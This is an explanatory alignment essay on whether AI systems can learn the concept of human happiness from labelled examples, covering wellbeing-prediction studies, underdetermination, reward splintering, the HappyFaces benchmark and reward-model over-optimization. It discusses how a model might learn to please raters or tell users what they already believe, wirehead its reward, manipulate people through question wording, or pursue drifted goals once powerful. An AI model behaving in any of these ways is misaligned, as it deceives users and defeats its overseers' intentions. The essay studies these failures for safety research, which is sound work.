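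They used *embedding models*, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The most striking result came from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which produces 1,536 numbers per text. They embedded the ETHICS scenarios and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the embeddings varied most, then scored each scenario by its position along that direction. Finding the direction required no information about which scenarios people preferred, yet the scores ordered 73.9% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 74.6% for BERT-large fine-tuned on the whole training set.

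Freire and colleagues still needed human labels to determine which end of the direction was pleasant and where to set the threshold for a decision. The choice of scenarios also helped a good deal. Workers had written them to differ in pleasantness, often with the same opening sentence, so pleasantness was a likely candidate for the main difference among them. In a random sample of web pages, the main difference would more likely be subject or style. Freire and colleagues count this selection as a form of supervision. They also tried fourteen models and five ways of phrasing the input. The 73.9% result comes from one of the best combinations, which they could identify only by using labels.

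The result is now mainly of historical interest. The best accuracy was 81.8%, using 300 directions instead of one and labels to set the weight of each, while Freire and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation in which GPT-4 reached 88% on ETHICS through prompting alone. But the result was early evidence that a model can learn much of what people find pleasant from ordinary text. In that case, the model needs to learn less from labelled pairs than Hibbard assumed in 2001, and the pairs mainly serve to identify which of the many things it has learned should count as the score.

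### Predicting life satisfaction in 64 countries

Ordering short scenarios is very different from judging how people's lives are going. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models could predict real people's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. They took 1,000 respondents from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey and turned each person's answers into a short profile for the models. The profiles included age, sex, country, income, education, health, religion and sense of freedom.

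The researchers compared four language models with ordinary linear regression, which predicts satisfaction as a weighted sum of a person's characteristics. The regression was off by 1.37 points on average, and the language models by between 1.57 points (GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B) and 1.80 points (Gemma 3 27B), with Claude 3.5 Haiku in between. The largest gap between a language model and the regression, 0.43 points, is about as big as the effect of losing a job or getting married. All the methods, especially the language models, were least accurate for people with very low satisfaction, who are the people a machine meant to make people happier most needs to get right.

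It is not very surprising that the regression beat the language models, since the researchers fitted it to the satisfaction scores of 80% of the respondents and tested it on the rest, while the language models had to rely on general knowledge. People who feel free to run their own lives are much more satisfied than those who don't, and satisfaction rises steeply with income, but all four language models underestimated both effects. They also overestimated the harm done by unemployment and poor health, and three of the four gave education much more weight than it has once income and the other characteristics are taken into account. The models may overrate education because people often write about it as a way to a good life.

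Differences between countries nearly disappeared in the models' predictions, even though every profile named the country. After adjustment for individual characteristics, actual satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it. The models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the United States, and Llama's within 0.2. People in Mexico, Colombia and Peru are more satisfied than their circumstances would suggest, and people in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe are less satisfied, but the models largely missed this. Their errors were generally larger in poorer countries with less internet access, which contribute less text to the training data.

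Pataranutaporn and colleagues then used made-up predictors to study how the models arrive at their predictions. They wrote fake research papers claiming, for instance, that people who listen to unicorn voices every day are more satisfied with their lives and people with a dinosaur companion are less satisfied. They also wrote five statements that moved gradually in wording from the unicorn to the dinosaur, such as hearing messages from mythical beings or keeping an ancient dragon as a pet. The models read the fake papers, which covered only the unicorn and dinosaur statements, and then predicted the life satisfaction of people whose profiles included one of the seven statements.

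For GPT-4o mini, Gemma and Llama, the predictions changed gradually from one end to the other. Reversing the papers' claims reversed this gradient, and fake papers on unrelated subjects produced none. Claude's predictions showed the same trend, but the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that the models rely on similarity of wording and do not understand the concepts.

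The experiment shows that the models extend a finding to things described in similar words. It is weaker evidence that they lack understanding, because these predictors have no real connection with satisfaction for a model to understand. A person who accepted the unicorn study might also expect messages from mythical beings to help. The models' overestimate of education's effect is better evidence, because it can be checked against the survey.

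Correcting such errors can have side effects. When the researchers told Claude that average life satisfaction in sub-Saharan Africa is lower than in most other regions, its predictions for the four African countries in the test moved closer to the real values but did not reach them. Its predictions for Latin America and elsewhere also changed, and it apparently gave different weight to characteristics such as income and health. The published version, *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (2025), advises against using language models as a substitute for asking people.

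That advice is based on models that were small or are now old, and none of them was trained for the task. Results from a stronger model on a different task look much better.

### Predicting which life people would choose

Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, asked people to choose between whole lives. They used 28 stories, most of them three to five paragraphs long, each following a fictional person from birth to death through work, family, friends and hobbies. They varied the details at random. The person could die at any age from 60 to 90 and earn up to a third more or less than was typical for the job, and some versions mentioned hardship at work or good health. About 3,000 Americans read six pairs of stories each and answered "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" Many came back for a second round. After weighting the sample to resemble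 the adult population, the researchers had 29,748 choices.

They gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs and told it to answer as an adult American. The human survey results had not yet been published, so the model could not have learned them from its training data.

GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Two people who saw the same pair chose the same life 61% of the time, which is a correlation of 0.22. When choices are evenly split, the correlation is the share who agree minus the share who disagree. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person about 66% of the time when it answered at once and about 68% when it reasoned first, which correspond to correlations of 0.33 and 0.36.

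This does not mean that GPT-5.4 knows people better than they know themselves. When people saw the same pair again about four weeks later, they repeated their choice only 74% of the time. The researchers estimate that people answer as if at random in about 30% of cases, and that in the average pair about 20% of people truly prefer the life that most others would reject. Another person's answer is a poor guide because it reflects that person's own tastes and lapses of attention. GPT-5.4 was much more consistent and appears to follow the typical preference. It picks the life the majority truly prefers in an estimated 86% of pairs when answering at once and 92% when reasoning first, with a standard error of about 12 percentage points on each figure.

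The model seems to predict the typical American rather than the individual. Its predictions did not meaningfully improve when the researchers supplied each respondent's age, sex, marital status and number of children, and even their answers to eight questions about their attitudes. Richer information may help more. *Position* (2025), a paper on simulating people with language models, describes a study in which Park and colleagues gave a model interview transcripts from 1,052 Americans. The model predicted their survey answers 85% as well as their own answers from two weeks earlier did.

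Abdel Haq and colleagues also estimated how much income people would give up for other things by dividing the effect of each detail on people's choices by the effect of income. They did the same for the model's predictions. When GPT-5.4 answered without reasoning first, its predictions overvalued a longer life by about 45% relative to income, compared with people's choices, and undervalued avoiding hardship at work by about 30%. Neither difference was statistically significant. When it reasoned first, its predictions valued longevity at more than twice the human rate, a significant difference. Reasoning made the model better at predicting which life people would choose but worse at weighing one good against another, which a machine with a limited budget would have to do.

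### Why the two tests differ

Language models probably improved between the two studies. Abdel Haq and colleagues also ran older and smaller models, and GPT-4o mini, one of the four models in the life-satisfaction study, was among those that did worse. But the studies also used different comparisons. Abdel Haq and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 with another person, while the life-satisfaction study compared its models with a regression fitted to tens of thousands of answers, which is much harder to beat.

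Suppose, as a rough approximation, that satisfaction among people with the same profile follows a bell curve. Using one person's answer to guess another's then gives an average error $\sqrt{2}$ times as large as guessing the average for that profile. If the regression's error of 1.37 is close to the lowest possible from guessing the average, using the answer of another person with the same profile would give an error of about 1.9. All four language models had smaller errors than that, so they too would probably have been more accurate than another person's answer.

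The opposite comparison is less clear. Abdel Haq and colleagues fitted a regression to the human choices, and it explained 20% of the variation, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45, higher than GPT-5.4's 0.36. But the regression was evaluated on the same choices it was fitted to, and its predictions can vary by degree, whereas GPT-5.4 had to pick one life or the other.

Even if they were scored the same way, the tests would measure different things. In one, people choose between two complete stories of other people's lives, and in the other they rate their own lives while still living them. One of the paper's sample stories is about Mia, a fictional folk musician who tours with her brothers, never marries and dies of meningitis. Many readers might prefer the longer and better-paid life of a married pastor, but Mia might still have rated her own life a 9. Age at death strongly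 affects which life people choose, but it can hardly affect anyone's answer to a survey at 50, because they don't yet know when they will die.

People's choices also differ from what they say matters to them. Abdel Haq and colleagues give the example of people who say that relationships matter more than income and then take the better-paid job over the more fulfilling one. A model that predicted those choices perfectly would rank the better-paid job higher. The life-story experiment has no data on whether such a model would also predict who ends up more satisfied.

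A machine that acts on its predictions must also predict how much its own actions would change people's wellbeing, and a model can be good at predicting how people answer without being good at this. For example, a model that is right about people on average can look accurate, but it is useless for choosing an action if its predictions don't account for what anyone does for those people. A model that rates everyone two points too high predicts their answers poorly, though it may still predict the changes exactly.

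Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested how well language models predict people's answers and how well they estimate the effects of interventions. They used an experiment on climate attitudes and behaviour, with 59,508 participants in 62 countries and 11 different messages or exercises meant to influence them. Three small language models predicted individual answers almost as well as regressions fitted to the data, with average errors of 24 to 26 points out of 100, compared with 23 to 24 for the regressions. But their estimates of how much each intervention changed people's answers were off by about 9 points, twice the regressions' error. The models' simulated answers also linked belief to action much more strongly than real answers did. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking action was 0.11 among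 real participants and 0.39 among those simulated by GPT-4o mini.

These results concern climate attitudes rather than wellbeing, and larger models may do better. But the usual remedy, tuning a model until its answers look more like people's, did not help here. Li and Ji gave the models examples of how similar respondents had answered. This produced the most accurate predictions of individual answers in all three models, but made the estimates of the interventions' effects less accurate in eight of nine cases.

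## Which concept the training examples pick out

A model can predict people's answers well and still have learned the wrong concept. Suppose trainers label photographs of people at parties, at work and in waiting rooms as happy or unhappy. In nearly every photograph, the people labelled happy are smiling, look happy to an onlooker, feel good and have lives that are going reasonably well. The labels fit all four descriptions. In this problem, called *underdetermination*, several concepts match the examples and differ only on cases outside them.

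| Concept the model might learn | Patient kept on a euphoric drug for life | Depressed actor smiling in an advertisement | Grieving parent smiling at guests at a funeral | Molecular smiley face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A smiling face | Happy | Happy | Happy | Happy |
| Looks happy to a rater | Happy | Happy | Not happy | Not happy |
| Pleasure | Happy | Not happy | Not happy | Not happy |
| A life going well | Not happy | Not happy | Not happy | Not happy |

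The table assumes that the rater can see the coffin but doesn't know about the drug or the depression. (A hedonist might say that the patient's life is going well.) Testing the model on more photographs from the same parties and waiting rooms would not show which of the four concepts it had learned, because a model that had learned any of them would pass.

Yudkowsky put numbers on the problem in *Magical Categories*. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65{,}536}$ possible images. A concept either includes or excludes each image, which makes $2^{2^{65{,}536}}$ possible concepts. Each labelled image rules out half of those that remain. After $n$ labels there are still

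$$2^{\,2^{65{,}536}-n}$$

concepts that fit perfectly, and exactly half of them would count any given new image as happy. The labels alone therefore imply nothing about the new image. A learner can generalize only because it has an *inductive bias*, a tendency to settle on some concepts before others, and its trainers get what they meant only if that bias resembles their own.

Yudkowsky illustrated this with an old story about the US Army, which is probably a legend, since readers who looked for its source found only conflicting retellings. In the story, researchers train a network to spot camouflaged tanks, and it correctly classifies every photograph they had held back. It then fails the Pentagon's own tests because the tanks had all been photographed on cloudy days and the empty forests on sunny ones. *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, by Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, reproduced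 the failure with a modern image model. The model was trained on tanks in bright light and forests in dim light, and it separated the two perfectly. On images without that pattern, it classified by brightness and mixed up tanks and forests.

Anyone can walk up to a tank and check that it is one, but Yudkowsky thought happiness was harder because people decide its borderline cases by consulting their other values, often for the first time. He gave the example of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to keep her alive. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine what to do in her case. Nobody in ancient Greece faced such a choice, so the considerations that matter to it did not affect the labels. People overlook this because they apply those considerations without noticing, so it seems obvious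 to them that a molecular smiley is not a smile.

### Telling two things apart and classifying them

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected in the comments. He agreed that maximizing happy faces was a bad goal. But he thought intelligence requires the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions, so a superintelligence would not mistake smileys for happy people and fill the world with smileys. The tank network failed because it learned from scratch on a small, biased set of photographs, and a superintelligence would have seen vastly more of the world.

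Yudkowsky gave Legg the same answer he had given Hibbard, that being able to tell two things apart does not settle how to classify them. Anybody can tell that a smile is unusual if half the person's face has been burned off, but that does not settle whether it counts as a smile. An apple is a red thing, a product of evolution and an economic good, and understanding apples better does not make one of these the correct category. He also drew an analogy with poisons, which share no simple chemical property because what makes them poisonous is their effect on a complicated human body. Similarly, he thought, good outcomes share no simple property because what makes them good depends on complicated human values.

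Legg accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. He knew that hemlock was poisonous without having seen any, because he had heard how Socrates died. A machine could learn human morality in the same way, he argued, since people constantly express it in soap operas, politics and phone calls about a break-up. It would need to understand people's values to predict what they do.

Yudkowsky granted that such a machine would predict people very accurately. But the category most useful for prediction is "things that people approve of", which includes bribes, flattery, drugs and arguments with hidden flaws. If Bob believes that a locked safe contains a diamond, his belief is enough to predict his behaviour, whether or not the diamond is there. Yudkowsky compared the diamond to what people would approve of if they knew all the facts. That hypothetical approval has no effect on how they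 behave now, so a machine whose only goal is to predict or manipulate them has no reason to work it out.

By the end, Legg and Yudkowsky were closer to agreement than their tone suggests. Legg said explicitly that having a good model of human ethics does not make a machine adopt those ethics as a goal, but he suspected that engineers could find the concept inside the machine and connect it to the goal without great difficulty. Yudkowsky allowed that getting from a model of what people approve of to an idealized version might be a short step if programmers took it deliberately. Hibbard's 2001 plan, which neither of them was describing, used a fixed recognizer. The planner in such a machine could easily distinguish a molecular smiley from a person while the recognizer gave both the same score, and it would have to distinguish them to determine that smileys are easier to make.

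### Predicting the raters

In the 2022 discussion with Cannell, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, gave a reason to expect a model to learn "looks happy to a rater" rather than happiness. He argued that the model can predict the labels better by modelling the people who produce them, including their mistakes.

Suppose raters label 1,000 photographs and get 60 wrong. Forty of the errors are predictable, such as labelling polite shop staff as happy, and the other 20 are random. A model that recognizes happiness perfectly would match 940 of the labels, while one that predicts how raters judge photographs would match about 980. Training rewards agreement with the labels, so it favours the second model. Having several people label each photograph and keeping only the clear cases, as Mazeika and colleagues did with their videos, would remove most of the random errors but keep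 the mistakes that everyone shares.

*What Values May an AI Learn?*, a January 2026 essay, makes a similar argument about honesty. In its example, users rate a chatbot's statements and reward the ones they think are true. Part of the system learns to predict the reward, which it could do by comparing each statement with either the system's own beliefs or the user's. Using the user's beliefs is about as simple, and it also predicts the reward correctly when the user is mistaken. The system would therefore tend to learn to tell people what they already believe.

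This argument establishes which model fits the labels best after unlimited training, but real training stops earlier. Networks also tend to find simple patterns first, and a detailed model of raters' mistakes could add a lot of complexity just to fit 40 photographs in 1,000. But this is less reassuring for a model trained on much of the internet, because it has already learned a lot about the mistakes people make. As partial remedies, the essay suggests stopping the reward predictor's training early or keeping information about the raters away from the system.

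Habryka also doubted that anyone has a robust concept of happiness to teach, since people struggle to say what they mean by the word. Cannell replied that people can predict fairly well what someone else wants, even in complicated situations, by imagining themselves in that person's place. That is a good answer for situations people can imagine, but a powerful machine could create situations that people can't imagine.

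### What large networks have learned since 2008

Yudkowsky used the term "magical categories" for simple words that people expect to produce all the behaviour they want from an AI. He mocked the idea by asking why nobody programs a chess player by training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves. Similar training has since worked for Go. In 2016, DeepMind tested a network from its Go program AlphaGo that chose moves without looking ahead. The network had learned from expert games and then from playing against versions of itself, and it won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

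Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in a later comment under *Magical Categories* that the post's main point was wrong. He thinks the number of possible concepts is irrelevant because networks do not pick at random among the concepts that fit the training examples. He also asked a language model about molecular smileys, and it gave the sensible answer. Habryka wrote in 2022 that Yudkowsky, like most people, had probably been surprised by how well AI systems learned fuzzy human concepts while they were still bad at many other tasks. *Alignment is proven tractable*, a 2026 forum essay, goes further and claims that people can now convey to a computer both what their words mean and what they want.

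These successes show that the biases of large networks suit human categories much better than Yudkowsky expected. They do not refute the logic of his argument, because he had already written that everything depends on inductive bias. Freire and colleagues' finding that ordinary text already teaches a model much of what people find pleasant is further evidence of the fit with human categories. The smiley test is weaker evidence than it looks. Another commenter pointed out that a model trained to please its raters would also say that molecular smileys are a bad idea, because raters like that answer.

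The *natural abstraction hypothesis*, associated with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, would explain why machines might share our concepts. It is the idea that many different kinds of mind will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts because those concepts reflect the structure of the world. A visiting alien, for example, would probably also group trees together. *What Values May an AI Learn?* accepts this for many concepts but doubts it for those that depend on the human brain. Love and laughter may be hard to learn for a mind that has no circuits for them, and kindness may be less natural than it seems to us.

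If happiness is a natural abstraction, smiles, pleasure and approval probably are too, and all of them match the labels. The hypothesis is therefore a stronger reason to think that a machine can learn what we mean by happiness than to think that the labels would lead it there. It does make some of the worst outcomes less likely, such as the machine learning a concept that fits every photograph but resembles nothing a person has ever thought of.

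Language models learn the word "happy" from the way people use it, and Phillips and colleagues (2017) found that ordinary use includes a moral judgement. People are less willing to call someone happy if that person feels good but leads an immoral life. A model that learned ordinary usage would learn this judgement too. If the model's scores were then used to reward a machine, the machine would receive less reward for pleasing someone whose way of life the raters disapproved of. A hedonist would call that a mistake in the training data, while someone who thinks a good life has to be a decent one might welcome it.

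### Knowing a concept and pursuing it

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, argued that a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would not interpret "happiness" so crudely. To outwit humanity, it would need to understand people very well, so it would know that they do not want to spend their lives on a drip of euphoric drugs.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to this kind of argument in 2013 by separating what a machine knows from what it cares about. A machine may understand exactly what its programmers meant and still pursue the goal they gave it. It would correct that goal only if they had already made it care about their intentions. In the comments under *Magical Categories*, he added that a system could be clever enough to design smarter systems before it was good at understanding human values. By the time it understood them, it might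 be too late to give it a better goal.

This answers Loosemore with respect to the planner in Hibbard's design. Even if the planner knows everything about happiness, the recognizer still supplies the reward. But Cannell had some reason to complain that people who use this reply often forget that Hibbard's goal was itself a trained model, so the quality of its training matters a great deal. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that the real problem was "communication", meaning that examples cannot fully convey the boundaries of a word like "good". If large networks have made such boundaries easier to convey, his argument is somewhat weaker. Developers can now use a language model as the recognizer, so that its knowledge of drugs, actors and funerals goes into the reward.

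A good recognizer is still not enough, because a system trained on a reward may not end up pursuing what the reward measures. Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes two ways this training can go wrong. In one, the system tries to make people happy but has a slightly different concept of happiness from ours. During training it tells jokes and buys flowers, but once it is powerful it shuts each person in a separate cell and pumps them full of opiates. In the other, the system has a mixture of goals other than human happiness, such as acquiring energy and memory, which happen to produce helpful behaviour together during training. When it gains more power, the balance between these goals shifts, and it spends most of its resources on things that have little to do with people.

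A better recognizer of happiness might prevent a system from drugging everyone with opiates. It would do much less to prevent a mixture of goals, since a system with mixed goals earns the same reward during training as one with only the intended goal. Soares worries that people confuse the two problems and assume that smarter systems will solve both, since GPT-4 could already explain why drugging everyone is not what we mean by happiness.

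### What rewarding smiles would instil

Turner doubts that anyone can predict which goals such training would produce. In 2022 he asked other researchers to imagine an AI agent whose trainer watches it through a webcam and presses a reward button whenever it makes him smile. Training continues until the agent is generally intelligent. Two common predictions are that the agent will kill the trainer and press the button forever, and that it will paralyse his face into a smile. Turner thought both were possible but had little support, because both depend on training leaving the agent with a single dominant goal that people can easily name.

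Turner expected a messier result because reward strengthens whatever computations came before it. The agent might acquire many habits that depend on the situation, such as telling a joke when somebody is nearby. He put an 80% probability on it being very hard to train an agent that, after reflecting on its goals, would maximize only the quantities people usually discuss, such as reward or the number of happy people. The agent might also care about something like how often it has to look at a cube in a blue room. This did not reassure Turner, who still thought something would probably go wrong.

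Wentworth disagreed that the result would be messy. He argued that training favours compact solutions, and that a general problem-solver with a few simple goals is more compact than a long list of habits. He guessed that human values develop from only some tens of simple drives. Turner answered that people, the only general intelligences we know, do not go through life calculating how to maximize one simple objective. Other participants questioned whether training favours compactness in the sense that Wentworth needed. Even Wentworth did not claim to know which simple goals would emerge. Smiles, button presses and other quantities might all have matched the reward during training, so a perfect record of making the trainer smile would not show which goal the system had learned.

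### Keeping several readings of a label

If the labels fit several concepts, a machine could keep track of all of them and ask for help when they conflict. Stuart Armstrong, a co-founder of the company Aligned AI, developed a version of this idea in *Reward splintering for AI design*. He treats happiness as a bundle of features that usually occur together, including smiling, feeling good and saying "I am happy" in surveys. But a person with frozen facial muscles can be happy without smiling, and a simple program can print "I am happy" forever. Armstrong calls it *reward splintering* when features that a reward depends on separate in this way.

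Deciding that a borderline case isn't really happiness is harmless in a dictionary, but not in a machine that maximizes happiness. Armstrong gives the example of people who cannot form new memories. If we decided that they lacked true happiness, the machine could sacrifice how they feel to its other goals.

To detect splintering, Armstrong has the machine look for several reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_k$ that all fit the labelled examples. Each receives a weight $w_i$, which is larger if the function fits closely and is simple, and the weights add up to 1. Let $V(R)$ be the highest expected score that any plan could achieve on $R$. In simplified notation, the disagreement between the readings is

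$$D = \sum_i w_i V(R_i) - V\Big(\sum_i w_i R_i\Big).$$

The first term is what the machine could achieve by pursuing each reading separately, and the second is what it can achieve with a single plan for all of them. $D$ is never negative, and when it passes a threshold, the machine has to stop treating the readings as interchangeable.

Suppose that people click "happy" or "disappointed" after talking to a machine, and that the happy ones usually smile too. The reward might mean clicks or smiles, so each reading gets a weight of one half. A helpful conversation scores 8 out of 10 on both. If that is the only plan available, $D$ is zero. Now suppose the machine discovers two more plans. It can pester people until they click "happy", which scores 10 on clicks and 0 on smiles, or tell jokes to people who smile but leave without clicking, which scores 0 on clicks and 10 on smiles. A machine that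 pursued only one reading could score 10 on it, but the best single plan for both is still the helpful conversation, which averages 8. $D$ is now 2, although the labels have not changed. The readings diverged because the machine gained new options, so a weak machine that lacks those options can appear to have learned the right concept.

Armstrong suggests two responses. The machine can judge each plan cautiously, mainly by the reading on which it does worst. The helpful conversation then scores 8 and the other plans score about 0. The machine can also ask people the question whose answer would best distinguish between the readings. Neither response helps if the right reading is missing from the list. A machine that had considered only smiles, looks and pleasure would rank drugging the patient highest on all three, so it would find no disagreement to ask about.

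Asking people questions also gives the machine a way to manipulate them. If it can predict how the wording of a question affects their answers, it can choose the wording that steers them to a particular answer. Armstrong proposes training it on examples of manipulative and honest questions. But he concedes that a sufficiently capable machine could eventually get either answer while asking only questions that count as honest. At that point people would have nothing left to teach it, and it would have to extend their values by its own judgement, with some added caution.

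### The HappyFaces test

Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, use the term *concept extrapolation* for the ability all of this requires, which is to take a concept defined in one context and extend it safely to a more general one. Aligned AI had released a small test of this ability in 2022, the HappyFaces dataset, described in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. It consists of photographs of faces with a word written across them. In the labelled images, every smiling face carries the word "HAPPY" and every other face carries "SAD". A system trained on them might learn to read expressions or to read text, since the labels fit both equally well. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong described such images as a toy model of *wireheading*, in which a system tampers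 with its reward signal instead of doing what the reward was for. A machine that had learned to read text could earn its reward by writing "HAPPY" on pictures of unhappy people.

The system also receives unlabelled images, some of which combine a smile with "SAD" or a straight face with "HAPPY". It has to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for text. A person can then look at one conflicting image and say whether the label refers to the expression or the text, which settles the label's meaning for all the other images.

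The difficulty depends on the *mix rate*, the share of unlabelled images in which the face and the word conflict. The best method in 2022, Aligned AI's own, scored 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and averaged 0.903 over mix rates from 0 to 30%. These scores are less impressive than they look, because mostly random behaviour can reach 0.75. For example, a system that only reads the text gets every word right and half the expressions.

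An earlier method called DivDis also trains several classifiers that agree on the labelled images, and it pushes them to be statistically independent on the rest. If happy and sad are equally common for both faces and words, a mix rate of $m$ gives a correlation between the two features of

$$\rho = 1 - 2m.$$

Independence is therefore the right assumption when half the images conflict. At a mix rate of 10%, the correlation is 0.8, and a method that requires independence forces the classifiers to disagree on more images than actually conflict. A related method, D-BAT, pushes the classifiers to disagree as much as possible, which suits a correlation of −1. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025), the latest follow-up, drops both assumptions. Its method, ACE, needs only a minimum value for the mix rate, which the user can set. This matters for happiness because in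 most data people rarely smile while their lives are going badly, and the user may have only a rough idea of how rarely.

Leask and colleagues also applied Aligned AI's method to their tank images. It produced a second classifier that fit the labels, and this one detected the tanks. The two images on which the classifiers' outputs differed most were enough for a person to see that the original had relied on brightness.

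These results are promising, but they come from a much easier problem. A commenter on the benchmark noted that it resembles sorting images into four clusters. Its designers also knew in advance that there were two features to find, whereas nobody knows how many interpretations of "happiness" a powerful machine would need to consider. The methods also need unlabelled examples in which the interpretations conflict. Photographs of unhappy actors can provide these for faces, but we have no examples from a world that a superintelligence has rearranged.

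Armstrong thinks that larger models have not solved the problem. In his 2026 essay *Value generalisation 2 the missing hole in AIs abilities*, he argues that a machine cannot correct mistakes about values the way it corrects mistakes about facts. If it misunderstands physics, it makes bad predictions and can learn from them, but no experiment reveals that it has extended "happiness" or "human" to new cases in the wrong way. He tested Claude 5 Fable, a current language model, with a disguised version of an ancient joke. Plato is said to have defined man as a featherless biped, and Diogenes answered by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong described the chicken only as a small, pale and rather stupid "fellow" whom somebody had grabbed by the neck, and asked whether he was human. The model said yes and even mentioned Diogenes, but did not suspect that the fellow might be a chicken.

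This is only one prompt, and Armstrong admits that its wording was misleading. Many people would probably have given the same answer. But the example shows that a model can reason competently about a concept and still misapply it because the description left out what mattered, just as a photograph of the smiling patient leaves out the drug. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, posted on 31 August, Armstrong (2026) says that his research programme has still not produced a general method for extending values to new situations.

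## What happens when the learned score is maximized

A reward model can be right about nearly every ordinary case and wrong about the case that scores highest. Suppose that happiness runs from 0 to 10, and that the model scores 999 situations in 1,000 perfectly but gives the remaining one a 20. A machine that searches for the highest score will pick one of these errors whenever it comes across one, because no correct score is above 10. If it looks at 10 randomly chosen situations, it has a 1% chance of picking an error. If it looks at 1,000, the chance is 63%, and at 10,000 it is more than 99.99%.

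This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Over-optimization* means optimizing a proxy so far that what it stands for stops improving or gets worse.

Errors in a score do not always lead to over-optimization. Suppose the score of a plan is its true value $X$ plus an unrelated error $Z$, both following bell curves around zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the fact that a plan with score $s$ is then worth, on average,

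$$s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If values and errors vary equally, a plan that scores 4 is worth 2 on average and a plan that scores 6 is worth 3, so searching harder still finds better plans. For the true value to fall, the errors must get worse among the plans that a harder search finds. Gao and colleagues had seen this happen with answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that length is good without limit, and a system trained on its scores will write far too much. A happiness recognizer could similarly learn that a wider smile means a happier person, which might be roughly true of people at parties but not of faces that a machine has altered.

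### The curve of over-optimization

To measure the effect, researchers need to know the true value of everything the search produces, and human judgements are expensive. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on this "gold" model's labels for pairs of answers, then optimized answers against a proxy and checked how the gold model scored them.

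The simplest way to optimize is *best-of-n*. A language model writes $n$ answers to a question, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. A larger $n$ means a harder search. To measure how far the search has moved the system from its starting point, the researchers used the KL divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $y$ and $\pi(y)$ is its probability after optimization. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and it is large if the system now often gives answers that used to be rare. For best-of-n it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the gold score followed the curve

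$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how quickly optimization helps at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the gains wear off. The true reward peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, it peaks at $d = 2.5$ and returns to zero at $d = 5$.

| Answers to choose from | Distance $d$ | True reward if $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.2$ |
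|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| About 200 billion | 5.00 | 0 |

With these illustrative numbers, most of the benefit comes from the first hundred answers, and best-of-n would need an impractically large number of them to do serious damage. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model a little at each step, can move much further from the original model. Its gold scores followed a different curve, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, with its own coefficients. It also moves much further for the same improvement, so a value of $d$ that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

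Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-n after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it fit a later experiment with up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their gains lasted longer under optimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

These experiments are now four years old and used models from the GPT-3 family. The curve describes how a proxy's scores diverge from those of the model that labelled its training data. It leaves out a large part of the problem, the gap between the labels and what people really want, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. For happiness, this gap includes everything that separates a smile or a survey answer from how someone's life is going. They also warn that the curve might not hold for systems capable enough to manipulate the reward model on purpose.

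### How far a given amount of data allows a search to go

The 2022 experiments showed that more comparisons help, but they gave no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simple model. Each possible answer has a true value drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The system learns from $M$ comparisons and may move by a KL divergence of at most $K$. Its average gain then cannot exceed

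$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question.

The data limit the gain because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and in this model the system has no information about the rest. At best it can pick the best of those $2M$, and the best of $N$ draws from a bell curve improves only about as fast as $\sqrt{2\log N}$. Ignoring $p$ and the constants, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by 41%, and going from a thousand to a trillion doubles it.

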